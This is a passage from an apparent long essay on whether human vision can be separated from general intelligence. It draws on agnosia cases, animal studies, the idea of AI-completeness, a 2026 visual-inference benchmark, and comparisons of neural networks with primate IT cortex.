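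This evidence is stronger than the backpack evidence, but defenders of a closed early vision have replies. Seeing the full photograph is a visual experience, so its benefit could come from memory inside the visual system. A smaller pupil changes the light that reaches the retina, much as closing one's eyes does. Brain scans of this kind track blood flow over seconds, so it is hard to tell whether an effect came before or after the person saw the animal. The effect of spoken words is harder to explain away. *How to (and how not to) think about top-down influences* takes the middle view that higher processes influence lower ones in the visual system, but only within clear limits. This view fits both the blotches and the Müller-Lyer lines fairly well.

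The dispute matters less than its intensity suggests for whether vision can be separated from general intelligence, because it is about how human brains work, and a machine could get the same result in a different way. It can still indicate where a machine without general knowledge is likely to fall short. If knowledge helps people mainly with faint, hidden or ambiguous pictures, a system without it should do worst on those and reasonably well on clear ones.

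### People who reason but do not see

People with *visual agnosia* have lost the ability to recognise objects by sight but kept their intelligence. Pylyshyn recounts a case that Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch described in 1987. After a stroke damaged the back of his brain on both sides, a man could not recognise familiar objects or his wife's face, and he had trouble telling simple shapes apart. His eye movements were normal, and his perception of depth and motion was nearly normal. He could describe an object's features, draw it from memory and identify it by touch.

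The man could often work out what he was looking at by noting its features and reasoning about what had them, but this was painfully slow. He could see the features and reason from them, so he should have recognized things well if ordinary recognition were just inference from features, as some psychologists had proposed. He seems to have lost a specifically visual step that joins features into a whole, and his intact reasoning was a poor substitute for it. As Pylyshyn points out, the case doesn't establish whether beliefs can influence that step in healthy people.

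The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists narrower losses, in otherwise normal people who can't recognise faces, see colours or perceive motion. Pylyshyn mentions the reverse pattern, in which reasoning is impaired but vision is not.

People born blind provide broader evidence that general intelligence can develop without sight. They learn language, reason, and master subjects as spatial as geometry. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight to smallpox at about the age of one, became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge in 1711. These cases don't show that intelligence could do without the brain tissue that sighted people use for seeing, because in blind people much of that tissue is used for other tasks, such as reading Braille. Blind people also get much of the spatial information that others get by sight through touch and hearing.

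### Animals that sort pictures

If vision and general intelligence are separable, good vision should also be possible without general intelligence, and insects are the simplest examples. Marr describes research on the housefly, whose flight depends on about five fast and rigid visual systems. One makes the fly land when the view ahead expands quickly enough. Another steers it towards moving targets that look small, using only the target's direction and how fast that direction changes. This system is tuned for chasing another fly a few inches away, but it will also send the fly after an elephant a hundred yards away. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that flies represent surfaces at all. Their vision is useful and needs very little intelligence, but it is far from the vision of shape that he wanted to explain.

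Bees learn to link a colour or the tilt of a bar with food, and they can sort patterns by their features. *A neuromorphic model of active vision* (MaBouDi, Roper and colleagues, 2025) simulates how a bee's small brain might do this. The model takes five overlapping snapshots as a simulated bee flies past a pattern. Signals from 5,625 light sensors pass through layers of 625, 250 and 50 neurons to a learning centre with a single output neuron. Exposure to pictures of flowers and natural scenes tuned the first layers, without reward. Twenty simulated bees then saw a plus sign and a multiplication sign 100 times each, with one sign paired with reward and the other with punishment.

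The simulated bees learned to tell the signs apart, and did best when they scanned only the lower half or lower left corner at normal flying speed. A circuit this small has no general intelligence, so the simulation shows that some pattern recognition doesn't need it. Real bees are a less clear example because they can also learn abstract concepts and solve simple number tasks, which suggests that they have a little of the flexibility that general intelligence involves.

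People need years of training to read microscope images of human breast tissue. In *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015) taught pigeons to sort such images into benign and malignant. The researchers used 48 images at each of three magnifications, half of them malignant. A bird pecked at an image on a touchscreen and then at a blue or yellow button, and got a food pellet if it chose correctly. Four of the eight birds saw full-colour images and four saw images in a single hue. Each bird trained on 24 images at a time, with 144 trials a day. Training lasted 15 days with upright images and five more with rotated and flipped versions.

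In the test, the pigeons had to sort 24 images they had never seen. Either choice earned food, so they could not learn the answers during the test. Their skill carried over to the new images, and removing colour or compressing the pictures reduced their accuracy only modestly. Four other pigeons learned to spot the tiny calcium deposits in mammograms that can be a sign of cancer.

The pigeons failed at a third task, classifying suspicious masses in mammograms as benign or malignant. The four birds tested memorised the training images but could not classify new ones. This does not establish that the task requires reasoning, because trained radiologists find it difficult too, and the birds may have lacked enough examples or sharp enough discrimination. Their successes are more informative. They learned the tissue task with no verbal instruction and no idea what cancer is, so the visual part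 of that task does not depend on medical understanding. A pathologist's job includes much else, such as noticing that a slide is unusual and deciding what to do about it.

### Machines with one ability and not the other

Image classifiers are a clearer example than pigeons, because they can't learn the many things that pigeons can. The network that won the 2015 ImageNet contest beat the most practised human annotator at predicting the contest's 1,000 labels, but it could not answer a question, plan a route or say what a dog eats. People used their intelligence to choose the categories and label the training images, but the finished network ran without them.

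Text-only language models, by contrast, are evidence that a system can reason without sight. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, takes in and produces only text. It solved about 80% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a demanding American school mathematics competition, on a single try. Most leading models now accept images as well. Text-only models have never received an image, but they have learned from a vast amount of writing by people who can see, so it is still unclear whether a system could learn to reason without such writing.

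### What a double dissociation proves

A *single dissociation* is a case in which one ability fails and another survives, as in the man with agnosia. It is weak evidence that the two abilities are separate, because one may just be more demanding. If recognising objects takes 80 units of some general mental resource and reasoning takes 50, an injury that leaves 60 units will destroy recognition and spare reasoning, although both draw on the same supply. The same doubt applies to the model that lost its skill at mathematics, but not at vision, when Kelly and colleagues cut its reasoning effort, because the mathematics questions may have needed more steps.

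A *double dissociation* adds the reverse case, in which reasoning fails and recognition survives. Damage to the single supply could not produce both patterns, because any loss that left less than the 50 units reasoning needs would already have ended recognition. Each ability must therefore depend on something the other does not need.

Recognition and reasoning may still share a great deal. Suppose recognition needs components V and S, and reasoning needs R and S. Damage to V impairs only recognition and damage to R impairs only reasoning, so the double dissociation appears even though both abilities fail without S. Pylyshyn accordingly treats such cases as *prima facie* evidence of independent systems, and says this evidence needs support from other kinds.

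The animals and machines supply some of that support. Some vision can exist without general intelligence, as in an image classifier, and some general intelligence can exist without vision, as in a text-only model. But each example shows this only for the task involved, whether that is 1,000 labels, two crosses or a set of tissue slides. To show that everything human vision does is separable from general intelligence, someone would have to build a system that matched people across the whole range of visual tasks but couldn't reason about unfamiliar problems, and nobody has done so.

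Some of what people call seeing also depends on knowledge. Marr, who did more than most to argue that vision can work alone, once noticed a brown blob quivering among the lettuces in his garden and correctly took it for a rabbit. He admitted that the visual information alone was inadequate. A short list of facts about gardens might have supplied the rest. Those who call vision AI-complete, meaning that a full solution would require human-level general intelligence, think that no list of facts would be enough for vision as a whole.

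## The argument that full human vision requires general intelligence

Researchers have called vision *AI-complete* almost since they began using the term. A problem is AI-complete if solving it fully would require, or amount to, human-level general intelligence. If they are right, a machine that sees everything people see would also have to reason about as broadly as people do.

The argument has three steps. Understanding a scene involves inferring what caused it, what the people in it intend and what is likely to happen next. These inferences can draw on almost any fact a person knows, so nobody can write out the necessary knowledge in advance. Applying open-ended knowledge to unfamiliar cases takes general intelligence, so full vision does too. How convincing the argument is depends largely on which inferences count as part of vision.

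### From slang to a formal definition

In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Yampolskiy traces the term "AI-complete" to Fanya Montalvo, who proposed it in the 1980s by analogy with "NP-complete". An NP-complete problem belongs to a large class of problems, and a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for all the others.

The Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, gives "The Vision Problem", building a system that sees as well as a human, as its first example of an *AI-complete* problem. It concedes that such problems "may appear to be modular", but adds that all attempts so far have failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seem to require. This sentence stayed the same for years except for its date, which was 1991 in the version Yampolskiy quotes, 1996 in a copy on Cool Jargon of the Day and 2003 in a later version. This record of failure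 is a reason for pessimism, but problems that were eventually solved had also gone unsolved until then.

Stuart Shapiro made the claim more carefully in a 1992 encyclopedia article, which Yampolskiy also quotes. Shapiro wrote that interpreting images may need general intelligence, and that doing it correctly implies general intelligence, "if we take 'interpreting' broadly enough".

Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, tried to make the idea measurable. They started from the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and added a person whom the machine can consult. The work of solving a problem is then divided between the person and the machine. A program that sorts 1,000 photographs by asking a person about each one needs 1,000 human answers, while one that first groups near-duplicates might need only 200. By this measure, a problem is a hard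 AI problem if every method of solving it needs a lot of human help. This is difficult to establish because nobody knows every method. In 2007 a program would have needed a person to tell 120 breeds of dog apart, but within a decade a neural network could do it alone.

Amir also doubted that such problems could be split into parts and solved separately. According to the University of Illinois, he thought AI researchers were missing the underlying computational issue by working this way.

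Yampolskiy's definition is closer to the original analogy. He imagines a function, the *Human Oracle*, that takes in a string of characters and returns whatever answer human minds could give. An AI problem is any problem this function can solve. A problem is AI-complete if it meets two conditions:

- it is itself an AI problem;
- a program can convert any other AI problem into it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input.

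The Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation, meets both conditions. People can do it by definition, and an examiner can ask any question that people can answer. Yampolskiy then argues that answering questions as well as a person is also AI-complete, because a machine that could do it would pass the Turing test. He argues the same for understanding speech, because software can read any written question aloud.

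Chess is not AI-complete by this method, because a chessboard can't hold enough information. Each of its 64 squares is empty or holds one of 12 kinds of piece, which allows at most 13⁶⁴ arrangements. That is enough to encode about 30 characters of text, too few for most questions. Yampolskiy lists vision as a strong candidate for AI-completeness but doesn't prove it.

### The photographed question

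It is easy to prove that vision requires general intelligence if the visual task is broad enough. Kreiman's *Toward a World with Intelligent Machines That Can Interpret the Visual World* proposes a very broad task, a Turing test for vision. The examiner may choose any image and ask anything about it, including how many cars there are, whether a friend called John looks happy or whether the picture is funny. A machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's.

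Someone can print any written question, such as why the Roman Republic fell, photograph the page and ask the machine to answer the question in the picture. A machine that can answer any question about any image can therefore answer any written question. People can answer questions about images, and turning a written question into a photograph takes little time, so the task meets both of Yampolskiy's conditions.

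The proof is valid, but it shows very little about sight. The only visual step is reading print, which post offices were already leaving to machines in 2012. The rest requires knowledge of Roman history. If the question were printed in Braille, the same proof would show that touch is AI-complete. A person with perfect eyesight would also fail many photographed questions because they didn't know the answers. Kreiman makes a similar point about language. He couldn't answer questions in Chinese, but that would not be a failure of his visual system, so he excludes knowledge of the language from his test.

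### Which limits leave something that is still vision

The proof works only because the task has no limits. There are several ways to limit it, and they leave very different tasks behind.

The strictest way to narrow a vision task is to fix the list of possible answers in advance. Edelman explains that a program can recognize objects from a closed, well-defined set by keeping a library of templates and matching them flexibly to the image. This strategy begins to fail when the task is to apply open-ended concepts, because nobody can say what the library should contain. Image classifiers recognize objects from a closed list without general intelligence, but this is only part of human vision. Kreiman gives the example of a program that recognizes John better than people do but can't determine whether he is happy.

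Another option is to ban writing from the images. That would exclude text about the Roman Republic, but not a photograph of a chess position with the question of what White should play. To answer that, the machine has to see where the pieces are and then use knowledge of chess to choose a move.

A better limit would exclude every question that someone could answer from a full description of the picture in words. This removes both the history and the chess. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to distinguish its test from benchmarks built on diagrams and exam problems, where a sufficiently complete description would preserve the task. The limit's weakness is that whoever writes the description has to know what to include. In *Throwing Down the Visual Intelligence Gauntlet*, Tan, Leibo and Poggio (2012) discuss photographs that all show drinking. A program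 could list the cups, hands, mouths and liquids without knowing that bringing a cup to the mouth is one of several ways to drink. They also describe plugging a network cable into a laptop. Finding the socket is an ordinary visual task, but they think it is harder to work out what shape of socket to look for and which way round to hold the plug.

Tan and colleagues reached a conclusion similar to Amir's. They thought that joining many narrow systems might produce a broad one, but that it would still lack a person's flexibility.

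The test can also be limited to what a particular kind of viewer sees. Kreiman suggests versions for rats and one-year-old infants, neither of which would require adult human intelligence. Yampolskiy, who suggests that vision is AI-complete, also writes that animals are as good as people at visually understanding natural scenes. If that is true, this part of vision can't be AI-complete, and his suggestion must refer to something more. The best candidate is what an ordinary adult takes in from an ordinary scene without special training, and the dispute is hardest to settle there.

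### The president's foot on the scale

The best-known example is a photograph that Andrej Karpathy, who later led AI work at Tesla, discussed in October 2012. In it, a man weighs himself while President Obama puts a foot on the scale behind him. Eversberg (2024), in *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"*, identifies the man as Marvin Nicholson, Obama's trip director. Pete Souza took the picture in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas in August 2010.

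Karpathy (2012), in *The state of Computer Vision and AI*, listed what a viewer has to work out to get the joke in a photo of Barack Obama. Some of the people are reflections in mirrors. A man is standing on a scale, although the scale is only a few white pixels that blend into the background. Obama has his foot on the scale, and a scale measures force, so it will show too high a weight. The man can't see this happening. People tend to be self-conscious about their weight, so the number will confuse him, and the people at the back are laughing because they expect that. The prank is funnier because Obama is the president. Karpathy estimated that a viewer works all this out in half a second.

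The later steps in this list are weak evidence that vision needs general intelligence. A person can explain the joke without seeing the picture after reading that a president secretly pressed his foot on a scale while a colleague weighed himself. A separate reasoning program could do the explaining, much as Meta used a multimodal model for reasoning and SAM 3 to outline the objects.

The scale itself is better evidence, because Karpathy thought viewers find it from the man's pose and their knowledge of how people use objects. If he is right, they need this knowledge to see what is there, before they can describe it. Larry Zitnick, then a research manager at Facebook, gave a similar example in a talk that Vice reported. He said Facebook's software could easily find a mirror in a photograph of a room, but that a system needs a much deeper understanding of the world to find the mirror in a mirror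 selfie. A Stanford Engineering article about Fei-Fei Li's work likewise describes much of vision as interpretation based on knowledge of the three-dimensional world.

This still doesn't show how much knowledge is necessary. Without understanding weight or force, a network might learn that people in a certain pose are usually standing on a scale, just as it learns that wheels go with cars. The viewer also doesn't have to get everything right. Karpathy thought the people were in a hallway, and he still got the joke.

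The photograph would also be a poor test of a current model, because many people have explained it online since 2012 and the model could have learned the explanation from text. A fair test needs many new questions.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense

Guo and colleagues released such a test in October 2026. It has 522 tasks, 288 with an image and 234 with a video clip. Each answer is something the image or clip implies but doesn't show directly. For example, the viewer has to judge whether a vehicle could fit between two parked cars, explain why a person stops running after a bus, or work out the hidden label on a beaker from the numbers on the beakers next to it.

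People wrote all the questions and reference answers. The rules excluded any question that a sharper close-up would settle, any that needed calculation or special expertise, and any on which the reviewers disagreed. Of 3,466 proposed tasks, 15.1% passed three rounds of review. Models answered in their own words, and Claude Opus 5 marked an answer correct only if it contained every point on a list of required points. Two other models regraded a sample and agreed with Claude Opus 5 on more than 95% of answers.

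Twenty people who took the test under the same conditions scored 93.1%. The best of the 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, with a margin of error of about four points. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 46.6%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, and most models were below 40%. The 25 models did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer on Humanity's First Exam.

| Domain | Tasks | People | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
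| Time and causes: what happened before, why, and what comes next | 134 | 97.0% | 58.2% |
| Physical layout: hidden things, fit, reach and other viewpoints | 176 | 94.9% | 53.6% |
| Social understanding: intentions, beliefs, roles and unwritten rules | 110 | 89.1% | 46.1% |
| Context: patterns, and the effects of a change | 102 | 89.2% | 55.6% |

To check that the questions couldn't be answered from their text alone, Guo and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra again without the images and videos. Its score fell to 6.6%, and it got only four tasks right on all three attempts. They instructed the model not to guess in this run. Guessing might have raised the score somewhat, but most of the questions are too open-ended for it to help much.

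The human score is probably somewhat higher because the reviewers kept only questions on which they all agreed. The social questions are the most open to doubt. One asks who in a room seems to be paying the least attention to a meeting, and Guo and colleagues themselves treat their results on people's thoughts and feelings as a measure of agreement with the annotators. But the gap is 41 points on physical layout, where the answers are much less a matter of opinion, which is almost as large as the 43 points on social questions. The selection process that they describe also doesn't favour questions that models get wrong, unlike the one for Humanity's First Exam.

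### Where the models go wrong

Guo and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 identify the main cause of 8,573 failures by 24 of the models. It attributed 53% to perception, where the model misread something the picture shows, and 41% to wrong inferences about what the picture doesn't show. It classed only 5% as reasoning errors, where the model had the facts right but drew the wrong conclusion.

Many of the perceptual errors concern depth. In one photograph, the "T" of a Wal-Mart sign appears above a stop sign, and the question is whether the letter would hit the stop sign if it fell straight down. GPT-6 Astra said it would. The two line up only in the picture, which is easy to miss when a three-dimensional scene is shown in a flat image.

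The boundaries between the three groups are less firm than the percentages suggest. One picture shows a robot lying upside down, and the question is what would have to happen for it to move by itself. GPT-6 Sol replied that it needed power and a program. It is unclear from this answer whether the model failed to notice that the robot was upside down or noticed but failed to see why that mattered. Claude Opus 5 had to classify such failures from the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and GPT-6 Astra's replies averaged only about 40 tokens, or a few dozen words. Missing the decisive cue was the largest cause in the inference group, at 21% of all failures, and some of those cues were in plain view. The 5% for reasoning is low partly because the rules excluded questions that need long deductions.

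The experiments with extra reasoning effort are more informative because they don't depend on these labels. More reasoning generally raised scores, but not for every kind of task. On questions about what had happened earlier, GPT-6 Astra lost 14 points when its reasoning effort went one level above "high". This fits the small effect of extra reasoning on the vision questions in Humanity's First Exam.

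Guo and colleagues then tested four of the models on 388 of the tasks as agents that could crop, zoom and look again. They describe the gains as modest, but some were large. Claude Opus 5 rose from 30.8% to 51.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 from 41.2% to 57.7%, using more than 42,000 reasoning tokens per task. The best agent, running GPT-6 Astra, reached 59.3%. Across the four models, failures fell from 944 to 759. Mistakes like the one about the falling "T" fell only from 102 to 101, because zooming in on a flat picture doesn't recover the missing depth.

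These agents used general abilities, such as planning where to look next, to make up for weak perception, much as the man with visual agnosia used reasoning to make up for his.

### Necessary or sufficient

General intelligence is *necessary* for full vision if no system could have full vision without it. It is *sufficient* if any system that had it and received the images would see as well as people do. The argument from AI-completeness is about necessity, whereas Humanity's Sixth Sense mainly provides evidence about sufficiency.

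Current models reason very well on many kinds of problem, as their mathematics scores on Humanity's First Exam show. But the best of the 25 models tested on Humanity's Sixth Sense failed almost half of a set of tasks that ordinary adults find easy. Strong general reasoning is evidently not enough for human-level vision. Unlike people born blind, the models received the images, but they still missed much of what was in them.

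A defender of AI-completeness can reply that a system with gaps like these doesn't have general intelligence. The reply has some merit, since general intelligence is supposed to cover many kinds of task. But if general intelligence has to include seeing what people see, then vision requires it by definition, and the claim no longer helps anyone decide what to build.

It remains unclear whether full human vision requires general intelligence. All 25 models combine vision with reasoning, so their scores don't show how well a system could do without reasoning. Newer models scored higher, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 23.5%, Claude Opus 5 at 30.5% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 44.6%. Better reasoning could explain these gains, but so could better visual training. A system that scored close to 93% on this test but couldn't solve unfamiliar problems of other kinds would be strong evidence that general intelligence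 isn't necessary. If developers kept improving perception but scores levelled off until reasoning improved too, that would be evidence that it is.

### Whether video could supply the missing knowledge

Some researchers think a visual model could learn what it needs to know by watching enough of the world. In 2012, Karpathy described this view as the idea that a clever learning algorithm and a lot more images, video and perhaps text would be enough. He doubted it because he thought that crucial pieces were missing, that the right training data would be hard to get in the right form, and that a machine might need a body and years of experience in the world.

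The case for learning from video is stronger than this suggests, because much of what Humanity's Sixth Sense asks about is visible at another moment or from another angle. A model trained on video of millions of falling objects would have examples of where they land, and footage from a moving camera shows which objects are in line. People who run for a bus and then stop have usually just watched it drive away. A model could learn regularities like these by predicting the next few seconds of a video, without anyone listing them.

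Other knowledge is harder to get this way. A film can show a man frowning at a scale, but it doesn't show that he is self-conscious about his weight or that he doesn't know about the foot behind him. A model would have to infer these things from how people behave across many scenes. Social understanding was the weakest area for 21 of the 25 models, which suggests that this kind of knowledge is hard to acquire. But these models learned from text as well as pictures, so the result doesn't test the view directly.

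Even if the approach worked, vision might still not be separable from general intelligence. If a model trained only on video could work out what strangers want and know, and what they will do next, in new situations, it would have learned much of what people mean by general intelligence, even though its designers meant to build only a visual system. Vision would then be AI-complete, meaning that solving it amounts to general intelligence, but the supporters of video would still have been right about how to solve it.

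## Object recognition in machines and in primates

Naming an object at a glance is probably the part of human vision that depends least on general intelligence. Neuroscientists call this *core object recognition*, the ability to identify an object in a brief view despite changes in its position, size, pose and background. It includes recognizing a tilted mug on a cluttered desk after seeing it for a tenth of a second, but not knowing whose mug it is. Monkeys can do it too, so researchers can record from the neurons involved and compare monkeys, people and neural networks on the same pictures. Networks matched primates on some of these tests about a decade ago, but they often succeed in a different way and fail under different conditions.

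### From the retina to the temporal lobe

In primates, most of the processing for object recognition happens in the *ventral pathway*, a chain of areas that runs from the back of the brain along its underside. Light first reaches the retina, which samples the image finely at the centre of gaze and coarsely towards the edges. *The importance of visual features in generic vs. specialized object recognition* explains that the signals then pass through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain, to the primary visual cortex (V1). From there they continue through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

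A typical V1 neuron responds to a short line at one angle in one small patch of the view. According to *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape in the primate ventral visual system*, neurons in the front part of IT respond to whole objects or faces, and keep responding when the object moves, turns or changes size. This makes the last step of recognition easy. Suppose a later brain area adds up the activity of many neurons, each with a fixed weight, and signals "mug" when the total is high. If these were IT neurons, the weights would mostly still work when the mug moved, but weights on V1 neurons would stop working as soon as it moved, because different neurons would respond.

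All this happens very quickly. In 2001, Simon Thorpe and Michèle Fabre-Thorpe put together approximate times for a monkey that sees a picture and responds with its hand:

| Stage | Time after the picture appears |
|---|---|
| Retina | 20–40 ms |
| Lateral geniculate nucleus | 30–50 ms |
| V1 | 40–60 ms |
| V2 | 50–70 ms |
| V4 | 60–80 ms |
| Front part of IT | 80–100 ms |
| Hand movement | 180–260 ms |

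Each stage adds about 10 milliseconds, which leaves little time for signals to go back and forth. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, concluded that the brain performs core recognition through a "largely feedforward" cascade, in which signals mostly pass from each area to the next without waiting for messages from later ones. They also wrote that the algorithm was still poorly understood.

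People can report an animal in a natural scene as soon as 250 milliseconds after the scene appears, and their eyes can move towards the correct picture after only 100 to 120 milliseconds. These eye movements come so soon after IT's first response that *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?* considers whether a route outside the cortex might help.

Core recognition is only part of what people do with objects. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) points out that fine discriminations depend almost entirely on the centre of gaze. To look directly at something off to one side, a person first needs precise information about its position. Tests that flash one object near the centre of a screen mostly leave out this step of locating the object.

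### What monkeys can stand in for

Researchers can seldom put electrodes in a healthy human brain, so most recordings from single neurons come from macaques. Macaques have the same sequence of visual areas as people, and both species recognize objects accurately in pictures shown for less than 100 milliseconds, according to *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex for Core Visual Object Recognition*. Both species also move their eyes several times a second, so they naturally see in brief glances.

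The resemblance has limits, which help show how far vision goes without language. In *Visual Categorization*, Wang (2026) discusses experiments in which monkeys learned to sort pictures by a rule and then had to apply it to new ones. They could do this for many rules, such as animate versus inanimate, but failed on culturally defined categories. They behaved more like networks trained only on images than like people. Images alone therefore seem to be enough for much of categorization, which supports separability, but they are not enough for some of the categories people use.

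### Networks that predict neurons

In 2014, Daniel Yamins, James DiCarlo and colleagues at MIT asked whether a network trained only to recognize objects would resemble IT. They showed macaques 5,760 images of 64 objects on unrelated backgrounds and recorded from 168 sites in IT. They gave the same images to the network. For each site, they fitted a weighted sum of the network's units to the firing recorded for some of the images, then used that sum to predict the firing for the rest.

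A neuron's response to the same picture varies from one viewing to the next, so the score counted only the repeatable part of the variation. The network's top layer predicted 48.5% of that part in IT, nearly twice as much as earlier models, although the network wasn't trained on neural data. The layer below it best matched V4. Among the many networks the team tried, those that recognized objects better also tended to predict IT better, with a correlation of 0.87.

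A related comparison that year measured how well IT and networks group pictures of the same kind of object when its pose, position and background vary. The latest networks equalled IT on this measure. Electrodes reach only a tiny share of IT's neurons, so the result applies to samples of IT activity, not to everything a monkey could do with it. Even so, it seemed that engineers might explain the brain more or less unintentionally, by building better classifiers.

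### Errors on particular images

In 2018, a behavioural study by Rishi Rajalingham and colleagues gave a reason for caution. It compared 1,472 people, five macaques and several leading networks on 2,400 images of 24 objects. On each trial, the viewer saw an image for a tenth of a second and then chose which of two objects it showed. The 24 objects form 276 possible pairs, and the team collected more than a million trials.

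The networks and the monkeys both confused much the same objects as people did when results were averaged over all the images of each object. On single images, the networks' errors were a worse guide than the monkeys' to which pictures people would get wrong, and simple changes to the networks didn't fix this. A network might, for example, find dogs and bears as hard to tell apart as a person does, but misidentify different photographs of dogs. This is a better test of how closely networks resemble people than the ImageNet comparison of one network with two annotators, because there are far more viewers and the errors are not mostly about unfamiliar labels.

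By 2019, DiCarlo's laboratory had collected hundreds of pictures that primates found easy and networks found hard, along with control pictures that both handled well. For the pictures that networks found hard, IT activity took about 30 milliseconds longer to contain enough information to identify the object. Feedforward networks also predicted this later activity poorly. The brain probably uses the extra time for *recurrent* processing, in which signals loop within an area or return from later areas.

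The delay alone doesn't prove this, but a 2021 experiment provides more direct evidence. Kohitij Kar and DiCarlo temporarily silenced part of the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, which exchanges signals with IT. The late activity in IT then carried less information about the object, and the monkeys did worse on the pictures for which that activity mattered. The "largely feedforward" account thus seems to fit easy pictures better than hard ones. Networks with many more layers predicted the late activity better than shallow ones did, so extra layers may do some of what the loops do, and engineers may not have to copy the loops.

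### Why better classifiers stopped becoming better brain models

Brain-Score, an online benchmark, ranks networks by how well they predict neural activity and behaviour in primates. For several years, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy also got better neural scores. Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found that this held up to about 70% accuracy, where the best networks explained about half of the variation in IT activity. Above that, neural scores fell as accuracy rose.

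The networks on Brain-Score come from many contributors, so Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison with a standard library of networks and another set of recordings. In that library, 111 networks (30%) reached human-level accuracy on a corrected version of ImageNet, and four exceeded it. The trend reversed here too. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was one of the four, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a small network from 2019.

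One possible reason is that the newer networks rely on different parts of a picture than people do. In an online game, people marked the parts of each picture that mattered for recognizing the object, and Linsley and colleagues compared these with the pixels that most affected each network's decision. The best-matching network captured about half of the variation in people's choices. More accurate networks matched people less well, and some relied on backgrounds or watermarks. The decline in match to IT isn't inevitable, since training networks to use the regions people had marked improved it.

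Other researchers dispute the decline but not the end of the rise. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports on more than 600 networks trained under controlled conditions. As the networks and their training sets grew, their match to neurons levelled off, while their match to people's recognition behaviour kept improving. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, extended the neural comparison to eight sets of recordings from macaques and people, and fitted a curve of this form:

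S = E − A (X + 10^λ)^(−α)

Here S is the match to the brain, and X is the number of training images, the number of weights or the amount of computing. The other letters are constants fitted to the data, and E is the level that S approaches as X grows. If α is 0.3 and the 10^λ term is small enough to ignore, each tenfold increase in X halves the remaining distance to E. For example, if E is 0.50 and a network starts at 0.30, three tenfold increases take it to 0.40, 0.45 and 0.475, by which point X is a thousand times its original value. The match levelled off in all eight sets of recordings, and adding training images helped more than adding weights.

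The controlled networks are better evidence about the effect of scale than a leaderboard, where many other things change as accuracy rises. A plateau is therefore somewhat better supported than a fall. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, November 2026) reports that networks explain about half of the variation in IT, close to Yamins's 48.5% in 2014, and that vision scores on Brain-Score have been at similar levels for the past ten years.

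Training on brain data offers a partial way past the plateau. Gokce and colleagues fine-tuned networks to predict neural recordings while continuing to train them on ImageNet. The networks' match to the recordings usually improved moderately, and for most datasets it was still improving when the recordings ran out. Several groups are now making much larger investments in brain data, worth tens of millions of dollars according to The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026). Neuroscientists disagree about whether the resulting models will explain how brains work or only predict what they do.

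Prediction scores are also less informative than they look. Gokce and colleagues found that the largest gains came from using more neural data to fit the weighted sums, which improves the score without changing the network. The scores also measure only how well networks predict neurons. Mineault describes work by Muzellec and Kar, who found it harder to predict networks from neurons. The networks apparently contain many features with no counterpart in the recorded brain activity. In October 2026, the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* reported that models which seemed to predict neurons equally well differed when researchers used them to design images that would drive neurons to a chosen level of activity.

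A network such as a scratch detector can be useful without working like the primate inferior temporal (IT) cortex. But the differences between the two make it less likely that higher accuracy alone will lead machines to see as people do.

### Moving pictures and an illusion

Most of these comparisons use still pictures, although primates see a moving world. *Better, But Not Sufficient* (Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar, 2026) compared networks trained on video with how IT activity changes over time, and found them better but still insufficient models of it. *Primate vision reveals a missing principle for robust dynamic AI* (Kar, August 2026) tested recognition when the appearance of moving objects is disrupted but their motion is preserved. People and macaque IT still performed well, but most video recognition networks did not.

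*World models*, networks that learn by predicting how a scene will develop, matched IT best. They also handled the changes in appearance well. This modestly supports the idea that a machine could learn much of vision by predicting video. But IT responds at first mainly to an object's appearance and later to its motion, regardless of appearance, and none of the networks reproduced this shift.

An illusion shows the difference more clearly. After someone has watched stripes drift to the right for a while, a stationary object appears slightly to the left of where it really is. In *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object...* (Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues, 2026), 22 people watched drifting stripes, saw an object for a tenth of a second and clicked where its centre had been. Their answers after leftward and rightward stripes differed by an average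 of 0.33 degrees, about a third of the width of a little finger at arm's length.

The team at York University in Toronto also recorded from macaque IT. They fitted a formula to estimate an object's position from IT activity 70 to 170 milliseconds after the picture appeared, then applied it to activity recorded after the monkeys had watched the stripes. The estimated position shifted in the same direction as people's answers, by 0.84 degrees in total, though the shift was statistically reliable only after rightward stripes. The corresponding shift was 0.002 degrees or less in five image networks. It was 0.019 degrees in SlowFast, a network for recognizing actions in video, and about zero in another video network.

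The image networks could hardly have shown the illusion, because they have no memory and always give the same answer to the same picture. Making their units tire as neurons do wasn't enough to produce it, but the shift appeared when the team applied the change they had measured in IT to the networks' features. The two video networks are a fairer test, though two are too few to support a conclusion about every current system.

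The study appeared in *Current Biology*. Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) presents AI's failure to see the illusion as a gap that AI meant to work alongside people should close. That may be right for a system that has to predict what a driver will see, but a robot that has to pick up a bolt is better off without the illusion.

### Shape and texture

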